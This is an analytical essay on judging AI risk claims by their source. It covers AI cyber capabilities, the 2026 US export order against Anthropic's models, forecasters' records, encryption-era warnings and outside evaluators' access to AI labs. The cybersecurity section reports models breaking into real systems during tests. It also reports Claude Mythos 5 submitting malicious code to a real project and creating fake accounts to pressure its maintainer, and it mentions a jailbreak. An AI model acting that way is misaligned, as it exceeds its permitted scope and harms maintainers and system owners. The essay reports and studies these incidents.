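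Attackers have exploited a steady share of these flaws, about 1.4 percent. Because the number of recorded flaws doubled, that share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws among those recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. If AI were only helping defenders list obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen. But the increase does not prove that attackers used AI to exploit these flaws, and some flaws recorded in 2026 may not be exploited until later.

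AI models can also break into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did so during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026). In a separate test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

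These incidents are strong evidence of what the models can do, especially since the companies had strong commercial reasons not to disclose their own, but they are weak evidence that criminals are using the models this way. Most of the warnings were about a different danger, malicious people. In these incidents, the models pursued a test too recklessly.

The prediction of serious damage has the least support. No public count seems to separate damage done with AI from other cybercrime. The risk may be growing, because companies find flaws faster than they fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Completed repairs may also have prevented some attacks,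 as repairs for the year 2000 problem may have prevented computer failures.

### The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

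Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

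The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Reuters obtained the letter, and Kim reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

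Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Three, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration.

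If those tests were sound, the Amazon finding was poor evidence that Fable posed a new danger. A model no more dangerous than its predecessors would have produced the same result, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Restricting Fable while leaving the other models on sale would also have given little protection against this technique.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because it was losing sales every day. It also chose which tests to run, and the government may have had other evidence that it could not reveal. In Anthropic's favour, the company named the models it had tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. It also said, even while the order was hurting its business, that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

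At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made such assessments. Other agencies had conducted no review, and he said none was required.

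According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an urgent block on the model, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

The bureau had its own interests. Kessler was speaking at a budget hearing, where the bureau was asking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. He said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release. The order also gave the bureau a new power, though Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law allowed it. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, connects the restrictions to an earlier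 dispute in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. None of this shows that officials invented the danger.

The dispute ended in a settlement that both sides could call a success. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude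 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but he did not say what the analysis found.

We can't score the order as a forecast because Lutnick gave no probability or date, and foreign spies could hardly exploit models that nobody could use. The safeguards also changed before the models returned, so a summer without incidents would be consistent with either side's view. The July test in which Mythos attacked a real software project suggests that officials were right to worry about Mythos, but it does not make the Amazon report better evidence about Fable.

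### Forecasters with less at stake

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and events that could be checked sooner. The group included experts in the subjects and superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Most had much less to gain from a particular answer than an AI company does.

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, about as bad as Amodei's forecast when it is read most harshly. Across the olympiad and three tests of AI models'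 knowledge and reasoning, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not generally reluctant to predict change. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50.

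An earlier series of contests had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low. These forecasters had little at stake, which removed one source of error, but they lacked the knowledge that people inside the companies had.

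The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions resolved so far and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or similar catastrophes, so accuracy did not help identify whose long-term estimates to trust. The result went against the interests of the institute, which raises money to improve forecasts of these risks. But 38 questions are few, and many concerned energy or weapons, so the institute could have missed a modest connection between accuracy about AI and beliefs about AI risk.

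Sceptics who expected AI progress to stall have also made forecasts that we can check. In early 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted "no massive advance" that year, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so he was right about GPT-5. But in September 2024 the company announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By OpenAI's figures, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 percent for the previous model. Marcus's forecast was wrong if o1 counts as a massive advance.

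In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would be able to earn A grades on five out of six of his exams before early 2029. OpenAI's GPT-4 earned an A on one of his exams that March. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models, said in 2022 that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions about a year later. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but then he would need to say what observation would prove it.

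Marcus, Caplan and LeCun predicted what AI would be able to do, and their predictions did badly. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted what people would do with it, and their claim about misuse in 2024 did well, even though the technology improved faster than most forecasters expected.

### Claims that are not yet due

Several forecasts by companies and their critics have dates that are still to come.

| Forecast | Made | Latest date |
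|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI may do most or all of software engineers' work | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" will exist, as reported by Redwood | 2025 | Early 2027 |
| Anthropic: AI could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds | June 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2025 | May 2030 |
| Tournament: the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that human-level general AI exists (superforecasters 1%, experts 9%) | 2022 | 2030 |

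Amodei's forecast about jobs has attracted the most attention. He gave a range of one to five years, so the earliest date has passed, and said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics (November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was reducing it there.

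A gap of 19 percent is large for something that hardly existed four years ago, but it is well short of half. It also compares one group of workers with another, so it doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared. A scorer would have to decide now which occupations count as entry-level office work and what baseline to measure job losses from, because the two sides will prefer different answers by 2030. The unemployment forecast is easier to check, since the American government publishes the rate every month.

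## A method for weighting AI risk claims by source

The most serious warnings about AI can't be checked against outcomes yet. Anyone deciding whether to act on one has to rely on the evidence offered, the speaker's interests, and how the speaker's earlier claims turned out. The encryption warnings are an example of such a track record, and they show that a short one can establish little.

### The encryption warnings, step by step

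Each row below is a distinct official forecast, and repetitions of a forecast count as one. "Late" means the forecast failed for years and then came true. "Unscorable" means the forecast's condition never arose, or no public evidence can settle it.

| Forecast | Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals will count on default encryption (Comey, 2014) | Adoption | True | Police met encryption in 525 of 1,735 wiretaps in 2025 |
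| Encryption will cover all papers and communications (Comey, 2015) | Adoption | Unscorable | No date, and providers can still read most stored email |
| At most 40% of criminal wiretaps intelligible within three years (FBI, 1992) | Access | False | Encryption frustrated five FBI intercepts in 1995 |
| Police cannot decipher criminals' conversations (Freeh, 1995) | Access | Late | No failures in the courts' count before 2012, over a tenth of wiretaps by 2019 |
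| Wiretaps and computer searches nullified (Litt, 1997) | Access | False | At least 53% of wiretaps unaffected in 2025 |
| FBI less able to stop terrorism (Comey, 2015) | Access | Unscorable | No public count of national security intercepts |
| British police lose Facebook's reports (National Crime Agency, 2024) | Access | True | Facebook's reports fell 39% worldwide |
| British police lose Instagram's reports (National Crime Agency, 2024) | Access | Unscorable | Meta never made encryption the default there |
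| Ability to fight crime devastated (Freeh, 1996–97) | Case | False | Murder clearance rate down about three points in ten years |
| Homicide cases stall and suspects walk free (Comey, 2014) | Case | Unscorable | "Could", and nobody counts stalled inquiries |
| Fewer arrests and protected children (National Crime Agency, 2024, implied) | Case | False | Arrests rose by a quarter |
| Threat to public safety grows as encryption spreads (Litt, 1997) | Crime | False | US violent crime rate almost the same in 2024 as in 2014 |

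Two forecasts came true, one came true late, five were false and four are unscorable. Officials did better on the early steps: three of the five scorable forecasts about adoption and access eventually came true, compared with none of the three about cases and crime. But if all the steps were equally easy to forecast, chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about 18 percent of the time.

Some of these verdicts depend on the scorer's thresholds, most clearly the verdict on the National Crime Agency's forecast about Facebook. "False" at the case step means there was no collapse, but encryption may still have ruined many individual cases.

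### How far a warning should move a belief

To apply a likelihood ratio to a warning, convert the starting belief to odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert back.

Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. An agency that gains from alarm then warns of it. At the rates used earlier, such an agency warns 95 percent of the time if the danger is real and 80 percent of the time if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.19. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.0625, or a probability of about 6 percent. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other sources.

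| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body that gains from alarm | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 6% | 1% |
| An independent body | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 27% | 2% |
| A body that loses from alarm | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 44% | 4% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any AI company or agency. The results are sensitive to the chance of a false warning. If the body that loses from alarm would give a false warning 5 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, its warning should raise the belief to 24 percent instead of 44 percent.

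Unlike a warning, silence is stronger evidence when it comes from a source that warns readily. Silence from a body that nearly always warns is fairly good evidence of safety, but silence from a company that would seldom admit a danger in its own product is weak evidence.

Some speakers can be hard to assign to a row. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions can respond. A call for regulation could be against his interest, because regulation would cost Anthropic money, or in his interest, because it might cost smaller rivals more and a slowdown that bound every company could preserve Anthropic's lead. One check is to ask what would happen to the speaker if people believed the claim and adopted the speaker's remedy. If the answer is unclear, a ratio nearer 1 is safer.

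### Setting the numbers from past claims

A track record can replace some of this guesswork. If *k* of a source's *n* past claims came true, a simple estimate of its reliability is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A source with no record therefore gets 50 percent, and a source whose only claim came true gets about 67 percent rather than 100.

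The estimate should be separate for each step, because being right about adoption says little about crime. For the encryption forecasts, counting the late one as true, it gives:

| Step | Came true | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1 of 1 | 67% | 16–99% |
| Access | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15–85% |
| Case | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1–71% |
| Crime | 0 of 1 | 33% | 1–84% |

The ranges are so wide that they all overlap. Forecasts about crime get a higher estimate than forecasts about cases only because officials had fewer chances to be wrong about crime. A source with 70 correct forecasts out of 100 would have a range of 60 to 78 percent, but no institution in the encryption dispute made anywhere near 100 separate forecasts.

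To turn this estimate into a likelihood ratio, a scorer also needs to know what share of all such dangers were real, whether or not the source warned of them. Suppose half of a source's warnings came true. If half of all such dangers were real, the ratio is 1 and the warnings added no information. If only a fifth were real, the ratio is 4, because the warnings raised the odds from 0.25 to 1. A new warning from that source should then raise a 5 percent belief to about 17 percent. Estimating the share requires records of dangers the source could have warned of but didn't, and public records seldom include those.

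When a source's forecasts depend on each other, its track record contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

### Cooke's performance weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known formal system for weighting experts by past accuracy. Each expert answers the questions of real interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied this method. The facilitator based the seed questions on past changes in food prices, then asked experts for their lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates of future changes. The researchers treated the range from lowest to highest as having a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

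Cooke's method scores experts on calibration and informativeness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that calibration measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as it should, and that informativeness is higher when those ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a set threshold get no weight, according to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019).

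The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, two experts each answer ten seed questions. The true value falls outside the first expert's 90 percent ranges twice, once on each side, and outside the second's six times, three times on each side. If the remaining true values split evenly above and below the experts' best estimates, the first expert scores about 0.83 and the second about 0.002. The first expert's opinion then counts more than 400 times as much, unless the second's ranges are much narrower.

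Such steep weights should predict well on new questions, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the test used the same formula that had set the weights, so it may have favoured them. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the advantage shrank on seed questions that had not been used to set the weights. Larger tests of that kind, by Cooke and Abigail Colson among others, still mostly favoured performance weights, but by a smaller margin.

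Ten seed questions may also be too few. The 2020 comparison cites an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Seed questions can also be related to each other, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

For AI, the seed questions would have to resemble the questions about risk. Experts can forecast next quarter's benchmark scores, but the Forecasting Research Institute's results give little reason to think that those who do so well also judge the risk of catastrophe more accurately. Mild weights, which never let one expert count hundreds of times as much as another, are the safer choice.

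### The procedure

The method for a single claim has five steps:

1. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately, and give each a starting probability.
2. Judge the evidence the source has shown as if a stranger had supplied it.
3. For whatever rests on the source's word alone, apply a likelihood ratio that reflects its interest and its record on that kind of claim.
4. Trace each repetition to its origin, and count each origin once.
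5. Compare the resulting probability with the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If outsiders can check how a company ran its tests and whether it left any out, the published results are as good as the tests, no matter who pays for them.

### A worked case: Anthropic's claim about automated research

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Because this claim is a reassurance, the company gains if people believe it.

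The claim has at least two parts: that the model couldn't automate research, and that the danger was therefore very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out in its review of the report that the second part doesn't necessarily follow from the first. AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, and that could also contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's assessment implies that the survey's likelihood ratio is close to 1. METR wrote that with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably disagree with the conclusion.

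The remaining evidence is Anthropic's own assurance. Suppose a reader initially sees a 5 percent chance that the danger was real, and thinks the company would offer this assurance with probability 0.95 if the model was safe and 0.80 if it was not. The assurance should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 4 percent.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from after the model's release. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key areas, and there were no public reports of the model automating such research. If METR would reach that view with probability 0.90 for a safe model and 0.30 for a dangerous one, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.5 percent. These numbers are illustrative too. METR had also seen some of Anthropic's private material, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

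The right response depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. An outside review that costs 1 unit and prevents half of that loss is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 percent, so METR's agreement is no reason to stop the reviews. A pause that costs 30 units and prevents the whole loss is worthwhile only above 3 percent. METR's tests would lower the probability enough to rule out the pause, which Anthropic's word alone would not have done.

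Anthropic's public report of August 2026 shows why unsupported reassurances should get less weight. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but put the speedup at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and though it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

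METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's records and staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

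METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. If the overall rate had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, so Anthropic's public statement may have been literally correct. It was still misleading about how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

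The November finding also shows why articles that repeat the same source should count once. A reader could have seen it in an Associated Press report on Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and in the articles by Brinsa and Bot Mutiny. All four rely on METR. If METR's claim has a likelihood ratio of 7, it should raise a 5 percent belief to 27 percent. Multiplying the odds by 7 for each article would raise it above 99 percent.

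### Objections to weighting by source

A warning from a body with a stake in the matter still raises the probability of the danger, as long as that body is even slightly more likely to warn when the danger is real. Critics of this kind of weighting often accuse its users of assuming that interest makes a claim false, but the calculation does not depend on that assumption. Interest only limits how much people should raise their estimate on the body's word, and they can raise it further if good evidence supports doing so. Freeh had a stake in his claim that police would lose access to criminals' conversations, and a moderate version of it came true two decades later.

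The method is weaker against the objection that unprecedented catastrophes have no record. With no past cases, the Laplace estimate is 50 percent and its 95 percent range is 2.5 to 97.5 percent, which is too wide to guide a decision. The decision then depends on the starting probability, the evidence presented and the downsides of the precaution.

The source of a warning sometimes hardly matters to the decision. If the possible loss is 1,000 times the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1 percent, whether the warning leaves the probability at 6 percent or 44 percent. But anyone can invent a disaster large enough to pass this test, so the starting probability needs its own justification, such as a detailed account of how the disaster would happen.

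A simple count of hits and misses can also underrate honest sources. If a body gives ten separate dangers a 20 percent chance each and two of them happen, it has been perfectly calibrated. Yet its Laplace estimate is 25 percent, much lower than that of a source that warns only of near-certainties. Where a source states probabilities, scorers should use the Brier score and calibration instead. They should also set aside warnings that led to effective precautions, because otherwise the most useful warnings would count as failures.

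Sources could respond by padding their records with easy forecasts. A company that got two of eight hard forecasts right has an estimate of 30 percent. If it adds forty easy ones, such as predicting that its next model will beat its last on some benchmark, and all come true, the estimate rises to 86 percent. Keeping a separate record for each step removes some of this padding. Comparing each forecast with what a simple trend would have predicted also helps, as does letting outsiders choose the questions. None of these measures would catch an adviser who is truthful about small matters in order to mislead people about a large one.

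### How far the encryption record transfers to AI

Encryption is one of several technologies whose history might inform judgments about AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
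|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer finds that encryption resembles AI in two ways. Both are mainly software and knowledge, which spread easily, and both have military and commercial uses that give governments legitimate security concerns. But encryption began as a government technology, while companies lead AI development. Encryption also probably poses smaller national security risks than those now discussed for AI. Vermeer chose the four cases for their lessons about governance, so the comparison does not test whose forecasts were accurate.

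The failed crime forecasts are limited evidence about AI risk because the possible harms differ in scale. Encryption took away a tool that police already had, and they could partly replace it with location records, hacking and informants. There may be no such substitute if an AI system does something catastrophic. The forecasts are probably better evidence of how institutions argue for new powers. An agency has much the same reasons to leave out dates, or to move from claims about adoption to claims about crime, when it warns about language models as when it warns about phones.

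Warnings about the other technologies are harder to check against outcomes, because people acted on them. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, but governments negotiated a treaty and set up inspections to stop the spread. In the 1970s, biologists who feared that altered microbes might spread cancer halted some of their experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Their warning was more credible because it went against their interest in continuing the work, but because they paused, nobody can say whether they were right.

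One way to allow for these differences is to count each encryption forecast as a fraction of an AI forecast. The officials' record on cases and crime is 0 of 3, which gives an estimate of 20 percent. If each forecast counts as a fifth, the record becomes 0 of 0.6 and the estimate rises to 38 percent, most of the way to the 50 percent that a source with no record would get. The fraction is a matter of judgment, but a fifth seems high for forecasts of catastrophe and perhaps too low for claims about what an agency needs.

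### Making records that outsiders can check

A public register of forecasts would solve many of the problems that make Freeh's and Comey's warnings hard to score. Each entry would state a measure, a threshold, a date, a probability and the precaution it assumes. A company could register a confidential forecast by publishing a hash of the text, which anyone could later use to confirm that the text hadn't changed. The company would have to number its entries and eventually reveal them all, so that it couldn't register opposite forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

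Someone other than the forecaster needs to count the outcomes of registered forecasts, as the courts do for wiretaps. An equivalent for AI could track incidents in which models broke out of tests, or the share of research tasks that models complete without help. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff, offer more finely graded answer options and report other indicators that would give earlier warning.

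Outside evaluators can examine evidence on the public's behalf when it is too sensitive to publish. Until recently, they often worked under restrictive terms. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but reported that it had done neither and that their conclusions had not changed.

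A veto does the most damage when nobody knows it exists. Suppose evaluators do ten reviews, three find serious problems, and companies block the publication of two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, seven of them clean. If the companies had announced all ten in advance, people would at least know that two were missing.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

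Each redaction moves part of a claim from step 2, where readers can judge the evidence, to step 3, where they have to trust the source. In the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted. But according to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

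In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publishing terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

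The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones the public knows least about. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests for access the company refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

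Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable.

Evaluators have interests too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally. The argument is sound, if incomplete, but it is also a case for giving Apollo more work. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it needs companies' goodwill to be let inside. An evaluator who expects to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, so evaluators should also register forecasts,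 and someone other than the companies should score them.
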